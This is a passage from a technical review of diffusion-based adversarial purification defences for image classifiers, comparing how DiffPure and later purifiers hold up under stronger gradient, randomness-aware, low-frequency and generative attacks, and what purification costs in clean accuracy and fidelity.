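| Random numbers known to the attacker | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
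| None | 47.27% |
| Forward noise only | 45.41% |
| Reverse noise only | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

Knowing only the forward noise barely helped the attacker. But with DDIM, where the forward noise is the only source of randomness, an attacker who knew it could remove almost all of the robustness. Liu and colleagues concluded that these purifiers mostly evade the best attack direction and are only weakly able to remove perturbations. They do have some ability to remove them, however, since the undefended classifier scored 0% under attack.

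An earlier paper, *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), seems to contradict them. It reports that DiffPure's robust accuracy was 67% with a single fixed noise pattern and 88% with fresh noise, and credits most of the robustness to denoising. But 88% is close to DiffPure's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, so the attack was probably too weak to show how much the defence relied on randomness.

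### Should robustness from randomness count?

Liu and Wei treat this randomness as a form of gradient masking, also called obfuscated gradients, because for most images, any given draw of noise still has a perturbation that defeats it. An attacker who learns the seed, the starting value a computer uses to generate random numbers, can reproduce the draw. Even without the seed, an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly gets a new draw each time. If a perturbation works on 20% of draws, ten attempts have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

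Liu and colleagues argue that randomness provides real protection. The defender draws new noise for each image, and an attacker normally can't know it in advance. To test whether one perturbation could defeat many draws, they gave an attacker 128 complete sets of random numbers and averaged the attack direction over all of them. This perturbation raised the classifier's loss much less than one made for a single known set. They took this as evidence that no single direction works for every draw, but they used a simple one-step attack on 128 images, and a stronger attack might find a perturbation that works better across draws.

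They also suggest making purifiers more random, and report that adding a random stage to the denoising improved robustness but slightly lowered clean accuracy. They also fine-tuned the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations, which raised DDPM's robust accuracy from 47.27% to 51.46%. Accuracy rose even when the attacker knew every random draw, so the model had become better at removing perturbations.

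Randomised smoothing, a related defence, classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label, so its answer hardly depends on any one draw of noise. DiffPure instead classifies a single purified copy. Liu and colleagues point out that averaging over many draws can make a classifier's response to small changes smoother, but that adding noise once does not.

It therefore makes sense to count robustness from randomness when the attacker has one attempt and cannot predict the random draw. Even then, the measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit. When Liu and colleagues increased the attack from 20 to 200 PGD steps and from 10 to 20 EOT draws, the DDPM purifier's robust accuracy fell from 47.27% to 41.02%. If the attacker can reproduce the random numbers, the relevant figure is 16.80%.

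## How well does purification hold when the attacker knows about it?

When Nie and colleagues introduced DiffPure, they reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Later researchers tested the same defence at the same budget, again with an attacker who knew the purifier, and most measured between about 39% and 48% because the attacks had become more accurate. The later figures differ partly because some researchers counted the result of one purification, others a vote over several, and others the worst result of several attempts.

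### Why the defence is hard to test

An attack on the whole system has to compute gradients through all 100 of DiffPure's denoising steps on CIFAR-10. Each step runs a network with tens of layers, so the gradient passes through thousands of layers in total. Backpropagation, the usual way to compute gradients, keeps every layer's results in memory. Kang, Song and Li (2023) found in *DiffAttack* that memory use grew in proportion to the number of steps. With a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images, their graphics card could not backpropagate directly through even 30 steps.

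Early evaluations approximated the gradient through the purifier. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, whose accuracy depends on a numerical solver. Others used BPDA, which treats the purifier as if it left the image unchanged. Lee and Kim proposed computing the gradient through a shortened purifier that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps.

Approximate gradients can mislead an evaluator, as they did with SODEF, a defence that uses a numerical solver but no diffusion model. In Lee and Kim's tests, the classifier alone had a robust accuracy of 53.69%. Adding SODEF appeared to raise this to 57.76% when the attack used adjoint gradients, but full gradients reduced it to 49.28%, which showed that the defence had made the classifier easier to attack.

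Randomness makes robust accuracy scores unstable. Du and colleagues ran three trials of an attack on DiffPure with the same 60 images. When they purified each attacked image once, robust accuracy was 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33%. With 50 purifications per image, it ranged only from 55.00% to 58.33%. Liu and Wei removed this uncertainty for the attacker by revealing the random draws, but most evaluations keep them hidden, as they would be in normal use.

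### More accurate gradients

Lee and Kim varied the gradient and the attack method separately. Under PGD with gradients averaged over 20 random draws, robust accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with gradients from the shortened purifier. AutoAttack, the standard test for adversarially trained models, left accuracy higher than PGD did with the shortened purifier, at 63.60%, so it can be a poor test of a random defence.

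BPDA was weaker still, leaving robust accuracy at 81.45%, although it had broken several earlier purifiers. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) confirmed that the purifier's gradient matters. DiffPure's robust accuracy rose by 27 points when they left that gradient out of their attack. This is probably because purification shrinks some changes to an image more than others. The direction that would most mislead the classifier at the purified image may hardly survive purification, and BPDA does not account for this.

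Other purifiers lost even more robust accuracy when researchers replaced BPDA. In Lee and Kim's tests, accuracy for the guided purifier of Wang, Lyu and colleagues fell from 75.59% to 24.06%.

Kang and colleagues solved the memory problem by saving only the images between denoising steps and recalculating everything else one step at a time, which kept memory use almost constant even for 1,000 steps. They also gave the attack a second objective of making the images on the denoising path differ from those on the noising path. This supplied a signal at intermediate steps, where they feared the classifier's gradient would fade or blow up. They reported 46.88% for DiffPure, almost the same as Lee and Kim. Du and colleagues object that the published code still used the adjoint method for DiffPure's continuous diffusion model, so its gradients were not exact.

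Recalculation can also go wrong in subtler ways. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found faults in all the earlier implementations they examined. In some, rounding could make the network run at slightly different times in the forward and backward calculations. Many attacks averaged over too few random draws, which left their gradients noisy. After correcting these faults, Kassis and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 48.05% for DiffPure with one purification per image, compared with 62.11% in the earlier test they repeated. Their attack took ten steps, while earlier ones took up to 100.

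MimicDiffusion is a purifier that generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the denoising. Standard software omits the path through this guidance when it computes gradients, unless the user asks for second derivatives. The original evaluation therefore had no meaningful gradient to follow, and it reported a robust accuracy of 92.67%. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing gradient and measured 25.78% by majority vote.

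Kassis and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation for the failures. They argue that an attack with accurate gradients steers the denoising network itself, which is a learned model with its own errors. Designers of purifiers had assumed that denoising carries any input towards natural images, where the classifier works well. Kassis and colleagues state their theorem as if the network's parameters depended on the input, although the stored parameters never change. In effect, the theorem establishes that an attacker can influence the purifier's output by changing its input, but how much robustness remains has to be measured.

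### One purification, a vote or the worst of ten

Let p be the probability that a given attacked image gets the right label after one random purification. Papers have reported at least three different summaries of p as "robust accuracy". The table shows how much these summaries can differ for two hypothetical defences, assuming that all wrong answers for an image give the same label.

| Quantity | Calculation | p = 0.8 for every image | p = 1 for 80% of images, 0 for the rest |
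|---|---|---|---|
| One purification | Average of p | 80% | 80% |
| Majority vote of ten | Average chance that at least six are right | 97% | 80% |
| Worst of ten | Average of p¹⁰ | 11% | 80% |

A test that purifies each image only once cannot distinguish these two defences. Wang, Fu and colleagues proved more generally that an unbiased estimate of robustness against M submissions requires at least M purifications of each image.

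The worst of ten is the relevant figure when the attacker can try repeatedly and needs only one success. Wang, Fu and colleagues give the example of a login system that blocks a user after ten attempts. Kassis and colleagues add that senders of spam or phishing messages may face no limit on attempts.

Wang, Fu and colleagues tested DiffPure on 512 CIFAR-10 images with WideResNet-70-16, a larger classifier than the WideResNet-28-10 in Nie and colleagues' main comparison. They suspected that different random draws in the purification have different weaknesses, so averaging gradients over all the draws can partly cancel the attack. Their own attack gives more weight to draws that seem to share a weakness. With one purification per image, it reduced robust accuracy to 42.54%, compared with 52.73% under PGD. Accuracy fell to 22.66% when an image counted as correct only if all ten purifications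 led to the right label. Another 46.3% of images got the right label on some of the ten purifications and the wrong one on others.

Part of that drop would occur without an attack. On clean images, accuracy fell from 90.98% for one purification to 76.56% for the worst of ten, because a random purifier occasionally spoils an image. The better baseline for measuring the loss due to the attack is therefore 76.56%.

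Kassis and colleagues recommended that defenders purify each input several times and return the most common label. The label then changes less between attempts, so an attacker gains less by resubmitting an input. Using corrected gradients on 256 images and the same larger classifier, they measured 39.45% accuracy under attack for a majority vote of ten and 17.19% for the worst of ten. Wang, Fu and colleagues had measured 31.05% for the worst of ten in their own tests with PGD.

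With the gradients corrected, the more specialised attacks were barely more effective against DiffPure. Under a majority vote, Kang and colleagues' method also left 39.45% of images correctly classified, and Wang, Fu and colleagues' method left 38.28%, a difference of three images. A majority vote offers some protection against perturbations within a norm budget, but Kassis and colleagues defeated it almost completely with broad, smooth changes that are subject to a different limit.

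The choice of score also helps explain why Du and colleagues obtained 61.57% for an attack that Kang and colleagues had reported at 46.88%. A long attack may test the image after every step, each time with new random draws. If the evaluator records a success at the first wrong label, a single chance error can count as a break of the defence. An image mislabelled on 2% of draws would have an 87% chance of being mislabelled at least once in 100 tests.

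Du and colleagues instead saved the attacked images and purified them again after the attack finished. One new purification per image gave 55.49% accuracy. Averaging the classifier's scores over 50 purifications raised this to 61.57%, because it corrected occasional mistakes on images that the classifier usually labelled correctly. The higher figure shows that many of these perturbations worked only on some purifications, not that DiffPure can withstand a good attack 61.57% of the time. Kassis and colleagues' results suggest that better gradients would have produced stronger perturbations.

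### The benchmark with exact gradients

Du and colleagues combined exact gradients with repeated scoring. They saved memory much as Kang and colleagues did, but they followed only the classifier's loss and did not use the adjoint method. The recalculation needed to save memory roughly doubled the running time. Their gradients matched those from direct backpropagation to within about a millionth where they could check.

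They attacked 510 CIFAR-10 images for 100 steps, averaging each gradient over 20 random draws. When they averaged the classifier's scores over 50 purifications, which acts much like a majority vote, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 41.76% against ordinary PGD and 42.75% against a version that adapts its step size. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes another purifier, reports a similar 45.83% for DiffPure in a separate full-gradient test that used a discrete sampler with 100 denoising steps.

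| Evaluation | One purification | Vote or average over several | Worst of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | 70.64% | – | – |
| Lee and Kim | 46.84% | – | – |
| Kang and colleagues | 46.88% | – | – |
| Wang, Fu and colleagues | 42.54% | – | 22.66% |
| Kassis and colleagues | 48.05% | 39.45% | 17.19% |
| Du and colleagues | 45.69% | 42.75% | – |

The fall from 70.64% is far too large to be sampling error, and several groups found it independently. The order of the later results is much less certain. A score near 45% on about 500 images has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus four points, and a score near 40% on 256 images has a margin of six. The studies also used different images and, in some cases, different classifiers.

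On the same 510 images, Du and colleagues measured 86.08% accuracy under BPDA, more than twice the figure for exact gradients. An evaluator who ran only BPDA would have concluded that the attack hardly affected DiffPure, whose clean accuracy was about 93%. Du and colleagues measured even higher accuracy under the adjoint attack, 91.67% on 100 images, which is hard to reconcile with the 70.64% and 74.38% that other researchers obtained with adjoint gradients. Different scoring may explain part of the gap, but results with approximate gradients clearly depend heavily on the implementation.

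DiffPure held up much better under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which allows a much shorter perturbation than the ℓ∞ budget. Du and colleagues measured 77.65% robust accuracy with 50 purifications, close to the 78.58% that Nie and colleagues originally found. Voting across purifications helped here, raising robust accuracy from 70.00% with one purification, but it slightly lowered the ℓ∞ figure. Voting favors the label an image gets most often, so it tends to help when most attacked images usually get the right label and to hurt when they don't.

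On ImageNet, at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, Du and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 22% with ResNet-50 and 34% with WideResNet-50-2, compared with the 40.93% and 44.39% that Nie and colleagues had reported. Du and colleagues tested only 100 images, so their margins of error are eight or nine percentage points. Their sample also seems to have been fairly easy, because clean accuracy with ResNet-50 was 77%, compared with 67.79% in the original evaluation. Kassis and colleagues got a similar result for WideResNet-50-2, 29.69%, using a majority vote of eight on 256 images.

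Robustness also depended on the images used to train the diffusion model. In tests by Du and colleagues, a discrete diffusion purifier's robustness on CIFAR-10 was 35.48% when it was trained on CIFAR-10 itself, 37.89% when trained on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and only 7.65% when trained on a food dataset. A defender who uses a public diffusion model trained on unrelated images may get very little protection.

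### Comparison with adversarial training

Nie and colleagues originally reported that DiffPure was about five points more accurate under attack than a comparable adversarially trained model, but Du and colleagues' results put it about 20 points behind. The top model on RobustBench is 73.71% accurate under attack, and its clean accuracy of 93.68% is about the same as DiffPure's with 50 purifications.

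Training that entry took an exceptional amount of compute, so models with the same architecture make a closer comparison. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a third-party list of a few leaderboard results, includes three WideResNet-70-16 models that score between 66.1% and 71.1%. Kassis and colleagues report 39.45% for a majority vote using an ordinary WideResNet-70-16 behind DiffPure.

RobustBench uses AutoAttack, while most of the lower figures for DiffPure come from PGD averaged over random draws. AutoAttack overestimates DiffPure's robustness because the long chain of denoising steps and the random draws obstruct the attack. An adversarially trained classifier has neither, so the difference in attacks probably does not explain the gap.

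Wang, Fu and colleagues found that putting DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier usually made it less robust. One classifier had a robust accuracy of 60.0% on its own and between 51.75% and 53.65% with DiffPure, depending on the attack. For the worst of ten purifications, its robust accuracy was about 35%. Another classifier fell from 53.1% to about 50%. Two other diffusion purifiers did less damage. One appeared to raise robust accuracy by 9 to 11 points for a single purification under PGD, but the gain disappeared under the strongest attack in the comparison. The combination may reduce robustness because adversarial training prepares a classifier for perturbed images, and the purifier replaces those with images that have different errors. The experiments did not test this explanation.

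For a defender who cannot retrain the classifier, even 40% is a real improvement, since an ordinary classifier scores about 0% under these attacks.

### The cost of an attack

Defenders can reply that such attacks are still slow. Du and colleagues' exact attack took about 18 minutes per CIFAR-10 image, and a complete experiment on DiffPure took nine days on workstations with modest graphics cards. ImageNet pictures are much larger, which is one reason their ImageNet sample was so small. An attack this slow could not alter live video frame by frame.

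The attacker also needs access to the purifier, or a good copy of it. Kang and colleagues tried two attacks that use only the system's outputs, and DiffPure kept about 83% accuracy under both. But a defender who uses public diffusion models, as Nie and colleagues did, should expect an attacker to have them too.

Attacks that need less computation already cause much of the loss in accuracy. On the same hardware, Lee and Kim's shortened purifier cut the attack time to about four minutes per image and left accuracy at 50.59% on Du and colleagues' sample. Wang, Fu and colleagues came close to their best result in only 10 to 30 steps, and avoided most of the gradient calculations by sending one combined gradient back through a single representative purification. Kassis and colleagues made their attack up to 41 times faster by running the random purifications in parallel and stopping once it succeeded.

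The defender also has to purify every input, including the harmless ones, and repeat the purification for each additional vote. But an attacker who wants to get one picture past a filter runs one attack, which takes just eighteen minutes of computing, and can then submit the result as often as the system allows.

Kassis and colleagues suggest that defenders could make attacks harder by making secret changes to the purification process, so that gradients from a copy would be less useful. They warn that such a design must avoid gradient masking, which would only delay the attacker and make the defence difficult to test again.

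## Which kinds of perturbation does purification leave behind?

The evaluations in the previous section mostly used attacks that change each pixel value by at most a small amount. Other attacks bend the image, change colours across broad areas or generate a new image. When DiffPure is used against these attacks, the classifier's accuracy ranges from more than half to zero, partly because adding and removing noise affects fine detail much more than broad structure.

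### Fine detail and broad structure

Spatial frequency describes how quickly brightness changes across an image. A sky that darkens gradually towards the top has a low frequency, while film grain, which differs from one pixel to the next, has a high one. The discrete Fourier transform splits an image into waves of different frequencies. For an image x of height H and width W, it computes

F(u, v) = Σ x(h, w) · e^{−2πi(uh/H + vw/W)},

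where the sum runs over all pixels (h, w), and u and v count the cycles that a wave completes down and across the image. Each F(u, v) is a complex number whose magnitude gives the strength of the wave and whose phase gives its position. In photographs, low-frequency waves are usually much stronger than high-frequency ones.

Independent Gaussian noise in each pixel is, on average, equally strong at every frequency, so it hides an image's weak high-frequency components first. At DiffPure's noise level of 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.322 on the scale from −1 to 1, which easily hides a single pixel that is 0.2 brighter than its neighbours. Averaged over a block of 8 × 8 pixels, the noise mostly cancels and its standard deviation falls to 0.04, so a whole block that is 0.2 brighter remains easy to see.

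The denoiser must generate most of the fine detail, but it can take the broad structure from the input, along with any perturbation there. Applying the earlier formula for a single number, w = αs² / (αs² + 1 − α), to each wave separately gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose the standard deviation s between photographs is 5 for a broad wave and 0.1 for a fine one, on a scale where the noise affects all waves equally. At t* = 0.1, purification leaves over 99% of a change to the broad wave and 8% of a change to the fine one. Raising t* to 0.3 still leaves 94% of the broad change. Waves in real photographs depend on one another, so these numbers are only illustrative.

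### Noise that adapts to the image

*MANI-Pure* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured which frequencies common attacks perturb most. Attacked images closely matched clean ones at low and middle frequencies but had irregular peaks at high frequencies. All the attacks concentrated their changes there, though the strength and exact distribution varied. The paper concluded that a purifier should aim its noise at high frequencies instead of treating all frequencies alike.

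Their purifier divides the input's frequencies into eight bands and computes the average magnitude Mᵢ of each. It gives weaker bands a larger weight,

wᵢ = 1 / (Mᵢ^γ + ε₀),

where γ controls how sharply the weights differ and ε₀ prevents division by zero. An inverse Fourier transform turns the weights into a map with one value per pixel, and the purifier multiplies the Gaussian noise by this map. During denoising, it also uses an existing method called FreqPure. After each step, FreqPure restores the low-frequency magnitudes of the input and keeps the low-frequency phases close to the input's, while the diffusion model supplies the high frequencies.

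Huang and colleagues' formula multiplies independent noise by a map, which makes the noise stronger at some pixels than at others. The noise remains independent from pixel to pixel, so its average strength is the same at every frequency. Their description of the noise as frequency-targeted is therefore not quite accurate.

Most of the measured improvement in robust accuracy came from FreqPure. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, with CLIP as the classifier, the basic purifier had a robust accuracy of 85.55% under PGD. Adaptive noise alone raised this to 86.33%, FreqPure alone to 90.17%, and the two together to 91.02%. With adaptive noise added to FreqPure, CLIP correctly classified about four more attacked images than with FreqPure alone. The addition also raised clean accuracy from 91.77% to 94.14%, close to the 94.73% of CLIP without a purifier.

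These robust accuracies are probably far too high. The same tests put DiffPure at 85.55% under attack, only one point below its clean accuracy, whereas attacks with accurate gradients left it with about 39% to 48% on CIFAR-10. The classifiers differ, but Huang and colleagues' PGD attack also took only ten steps. Their results are better evidence that preserving low frequencies helps on clean images than that it improves robustness. FreqPure could even help an attacker who perturbs the low frequencies, because it repeatedly copies them from the attacked input.

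### Bending the image

Spatial attacks bend outlines by moving pixels slightly instead of changing their values directly. Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure against one called StAdv, along with ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, using a ResNet-50 classifier on CIFAR-10. They compared DiffPure with classifiers that other researchers had adversarially trained, each on only one of the three attacks.

| Defence | ℓ∞ (8/255) | ℓ2 (1.0) | StAdv (0.05) |
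|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ℓ∞ attacks | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Trained on ℓ2 attacks | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Trained on StAdv | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| DiffPure | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

Adversarial training gave little protection against kinds of attack the classifier had not trained on, particularly when it trained on StAdv and faced one of the other two, or the reverse. DiffPure had not trained on any of the three, yet against StAdv it slightly outperformed even the classifier trained on that attack. This is the best argument for purification when a defender does not know which attack to expect.

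The best noise level still depended on the attack. In a separate test with smaller ℓ2 perturbations, robust accuracy peaked at t* = 0.075 for ℓ∞ attacks, 0.1 for ℓ2 and 0.15 for StAdv. Nie and colleagues took this to mean that StAdv disturbed the images most. For the table, they used 0.125 against all three attacks.

DiffPure's scores in the table were computed with the same approximate gradients as the original 70.64%, which later fell by more than 20 points, so 55.0% is probably too high as well. But a stronger spatial attack may have to distort the picture noticeably. Kassis and colleagues found that StAdv could not defeat purification combined with a majority vote while keeping its perturbations inconspicuous.

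### Broad, smooth changes

Nie and colleagues assumed that adversarial perturbations are "small local structures" that noise gradually smooths away. They acknowledged that DiffPure cannot correct colour-related corruptions. A uniform colour shift has the lowest possible frequency, so noise hardly hides it.

Kassis and colleagues designed an attack around this weakness. Ordinary attacks adjust each pixel separately, which produces fine patterns that the purifier's noise can mask. Their low-frequency attack adds a change to the image and then passes the result through a chain of smoothing filters. Each filter replaces every pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, and the attack learns separate weights for each pixel. This spreads the changes over neighbouring pixels and concentrates them where people are least likely to notice.

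The attack has no norm budget. Instead, it limits a measure called LPIPS, which compares two images by the features that a trained network extracts from them and is lower for images that look more alike. The attacker adjusts δ and the filter weights to minimise

L(F(x + δ), y) + c · max(LPIPS(x, F(x + δ)) − 0.05, 0),

where F is the chain of filters, c is a constant, and L is low when the purifier and classifier together give a label other than the correct one, y. The second term is zero as long as the LPIPS distance stays within 0.05, and the attack discards any result that exceeds it.

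With a majority vote, DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 2.73% with one classifier and 3.13% with a larger one, compared with 39.45% for the larger classifier under the ℓ∞ attack. On ImageNet, it was 0% with all three classifiers tested. Using DiffPure with an adversarially trained classifier did not help; accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.78%.

The comparison with ℓ∞ attacks does not isolate the effect of frequency, because the new limit also allows larger changes to individual pixel values. Smoothness may have helped mainly by making those larger changes hard to see. Kassis and colleagues took the LPIPS threshold from earlier research and provided sample images, but they did not run a new study with human viewers.

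### A purifier that withstands the low-frequency attack

Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, reproduced the collapse. Under the low-frequency attack on CIFAR-10, they measured 0.0% robust accuracy both for DiffPure with a newer diffusion model, EDM, and for a purifier that denoises in a single step. A variant of TARO, their own purifier, scored 90.10%.

TARO starts with the attacked image and adjusts it repeatedly. In the two-scale version, each round works as follows.

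1. Make two noisy copies of the current image, one with a little noise and one with more.
2. Denoise each copy in one step. The first result, u_f, keeps more detail but may also keep more of the perturbation. The second, u_c, is smoother and less affected by the attack, but it may lose detail that determines the label.
3. Combine them into a target, u_c + γ(u_f − u_c), and move the current image towards it.

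With γ between 0 and 1, the target lies between the two results. A γ above 1 exaggerates their difference. For example, if a pixel is 0.60 in u_f and 0.50 in u_c, γ = 1.5 gives a target of 0.65.

It is unclear how much the second scale contributes. At γ = 1 the target is u_f, and robust accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack was already 85.93%. Accuracy rose to 87.04% at γ = 1.5, a gain smaller than the reported error of 1.8 points, and fell to 55.79% at γ = 3. The second scale appeared to help more against ℓ2 attacks, where raising γ from 1 to 2 increased robust accuracy from 63.40% to 72.91%.

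The variant that scored 90.10% also includes a learned model of adversarial perturbations, which is used to check whether the difference between the input and the purified image looks like an attack. Training that model requires adversarial examples, so the defence loses some of the advantage of not having to anticipate the attack. An earlier purifier with such a model but only one noise scale scored 85.41%, so the learned model may account for much of the resistance. Wesego and Rooshenas did not report a low-frequency result for plain TARO, but its result under an ℓ2 attack is not encouraging. It scored 69.21%, well below the 82.11% they list for DiffPure, and they suggest that smoother, more widely spread distortions are harder for it. Adding a penalty for disagreement between the two noise scales raised the ℓ2 score to 88.99%.

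The low-frequency test used 64 images in each of three trials. A score of 90% on 64 images has a margin of error of about seven points, so even the lead over the earlier purifier is uncertain. Wesego and Rooshenas also used a one-step approximation of the gradient in their main ℓ∞ test, where plain TARO scored 88.27%. Under AutoAttack with gradients through the whole process, plain TARO scored 71.09% on 128 images, while the variant with the learned model scored 87.50%. The variant may be more robust, but all the results come from its own developers, and earlier purifiers looked similarly strong until other researchers attacked them.

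### Pictures with no clean original

In an unrestricted attack, the attacker uses a generative model to produce a picture of, say, a cat, and steers the generation towards one that the classifier mislabels. The attack has no norm budget and isn't confined to a patch. There may be no clean original for a purifier to recover.

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, tested DiffPure against AdvDiff, an attack of this kind. Robust accuracy was 21.56% on CIFAR-10-style images and 24.82% on ImageNet-style ones, compared with 95.42% and 91.48% on pictures generated without adversarial steering. The correct label is the class requested from the generator, so the scores also depend on whether the steered pictures still show that class.

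Dai and colleagues define an unrestricted adversarial image as one that fools the classifier, and their definition does not mention a purifier. If their attacks followed this definition, the low scores are surprising, because DiffPure kept 89.58% accuracy when an ℓ∞ attacker ignored the purifier. They suggest that purification fails because the attacker generated the images with the same diffusion model that the purifier uses, so the model treats them as realistic. But this does not explain their ImageNet test. The attack there used a latent diffusion model, which generates a compressed representation of the image, while DiffPure works directly on pixels. Images from any good generator may be realistic enough that a purifier changes them little.

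DiffPure did much better against a second attack, which modifies a real photograph through a diffusion model. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 59.15%, compared with 68.22% on clean images. (The attack is called DiffAttack but is unrelated to Kang and colleagues' method.)

Dai and colleagues' own purifier blurs the image and then restores detail with a diffusion model trained to sharpen low-resolution pictures. Its best scores against AdvDiff were 37.66% on CIFAR-10 and 43.09% on ImageNet, better than DiffPure's but still low. It scored much higher against attacks with a norm budget, but the white-box tests computed gradients only through the diffusion model. The blocked gradient in the blurring stage, which Dai and colleagues present as a strength, is a form of obfuscated gradients. An attacker could easily get around it because averaging neighbouring pixels has a known gradient.

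### Perturbations that cannot adapt

Some people add adversarial perturbations to their own pictures before publishing them, so that AI tools fail to edit them or imitate their style. Here the perturbation is the defence, and the person who purifies the picture is the attacker. The owner must choose the perturbation before knowing which purifier or editing model someone will use, and cannot change it once the picture is published.

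In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six perturbation methods meant to protect pictures from editing, using 2,100 editing tasks. Purification largely restored the ability to edit the pictures, and once a picture had been successfully purified, it could be edited any number of times. They think this is mainly because the perturbations were designed for one model and transfer poorly to others. Their tests measured edit quality rather than classification accuracy, but the results are consistent with DiffPure's strong performance against attackers who ignore the purifier.

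The table compares the evidence by type of perturbation. Percentages are robust accuracies for DiffPure unless the table names another purifier.

| Perturbation | Evidence | What the attacker or image owner knew |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes, ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | 39.45% on CIFAR-10 with a majority vote (Kassis and colleagues) | Classifier and purifier |
| Spatial distortion | 55.0% on CIFAR-10, with approximate gradients (Nie and colleagues) | Classifier and purifier |
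| Broad, smooth changes | 2.73% to 3.13% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet (Kassis and colleagues); 0.0% on CIFAR-10 (Wesego and Rooshenas) | Classifier and purifier |
| Broad, smooth changes against TARO with a learned attack model | 90.10% on CIFAR-10, in the developers' own small test (Wesego and Rooshenas) | Classifier and purifier |
| Newly generated pictures | 21.56% on CIFAR-10 and 24.82% on ImageNet (Dai and colleagues) | Classifier; apparently not the purifier |
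| Real photographs altered by a diffusion model | 59.15% on ImageNet (Dai and colleagues) | Classifier; apparently not the purifier |
| Protection against AI editing | Other purifiers largely restored editing (Zhao and colleagues) | Neither the purifier nor the eventual editing model |

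## What does purification cost in fidelity, clean accuracy and time?

Adding more noise helps DiffPure withstand more attacks but also causes more mistakes on clean images. *ADBM* measures this trade-off on 512 CIFAR-10 images, varying the forward process from 100 to 150 of its 1,000 steps (noise levels t* of 0.1 to 0.15). The researchers attacked each version at 8/255 with exact gradients, using 200 PGD steps and 20 random draws per step.

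| Forward steps | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92.38% | 42.16% |
| 110 | 91.21% | 43.75% |
| 120 | 91.01% | 44.53% |
| 130 | 89.84% | 47.85% |
| 140 | 89.45% | 48.43% |
| 150 | 87.89% | 49.02% |

Increasing the noise from 100 diffusion steps to 150 lowers clean accuracy by 4.49 points and raises robust accuracy by 6.86 points. If all mistakes are equally bad, the extra noise is worthwhile only when attackers supply more than about 40% of the inputs. If they supply 1%, it is worthwhile only when a successful attack does more than about 65 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake.

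Even the lowest setting reduces clean accuracy. In these tests, DiffPure lowered the classifier's clean accuracy from 97.02% to about 92.5% on CIFAR-10, and from 98.11% to 93.9% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The loss can be larger on harder tasks. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, a classifier's clean accuracy fell from 69.49% to 59.6% with the improved purifier that *ADBM* proposes.

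### What clean accuracy leaves out

A purified image can keep its label and still lose a lot of its content. Pixel fidelity is closeness in raw pixel values, which researchers usually measure by ℓ2 distance. Perceptual fidelity is closeness as people see it. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which Kassis and colleagues used to limit their low-frequency attack, measures it by comparing a pretrained network's features for the two images at each layer l and position (h, w):

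LPIPS(x, y) = Σ_l (1 / H_l W_l) Σ_{h,w} ‖w_l ⊙ (φ_l(x)_{hw} − φ_l(y)_{hw})‖².

Here φ_l(x)_{hw} is the list of features at one position, scaled to length 1, and H_l and W_l are the layer's height and width. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The weights w_l come from experiments in which people judged which of two altered images looked more like an original. Identical images score 0.

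Neither ℓ2 distance nor LPIPS establishes that an image still means the same thing. In a 224 × 224 pixel photograph of a 30 km/h speed limit sign, turning the 3 into an 8 might take 60 pixels changed from white to black, which is an ℓ2 distance of 13.4. Brightening the whole photograph by 10/255 gives a larger distance, 15.2, but nobody would misread the sign. LPIPS could also be low despite the altered digit, because it averages over all positions and the digit covers very few of them.

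Whether purification preserves an image's meaning also depends on the task. *NADD* shows reconstructions of a photograph of a panda with a bamboo stick, made with the kind of diffusion model that DiffPure uses. Fine details such as the stick began to disappear when the noise had a standard deviation of 4, and the panda was no longer recognisable at 16. DiffPure's setting for ImageNet is about 0.5 on the same scale. A classifier can output "panda" without the stick, but a model can't fully describe the scene without it. Small print is similarly easy to lose. The drop in clean accuracy is therefore a lower limit on the damage for any task that needs more than the label.

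### Steering with the input image

A purifier could use more noise if something else kept the result close to the original. Wang, Lyu and colleagues use the input image for this in GDMP, their guided purifier. At each denoising step, GDMP adds noise to a copy of the input until it is as noisy as the partly denoised image x(t), and then shifts x(t) towards this copy by

−s_t · Σ · ∇D(x(t), x_adv(t)),

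where D measures the difference between the two (the mean squared difference, or SSIM with its sign reversed), Σ is the variance of the denoising step and s_t sets the strength of the guidance. An attacked image has nearly the same pixel values as the clean one, so staying close to it also keeps the result close to the clean image.

The copy contains the perturbation as well, however. Wang and colleagues therefore made the guidance strong when noise hides the perturbation and weak when it does not:

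s_t = a · 3√(1 − α(t)) / (γ√α(t)),

where γ is the largest change the attacker can make to a pixel value and a is a constant chosen by experiment. In their main CIFAR-10 test, GDMP added 36 steps of noise, removed it, and repeated this four times, because several short rounds worked better than one long one. By the formula, the guidance at step 10 is about a third as strong as at step 36.

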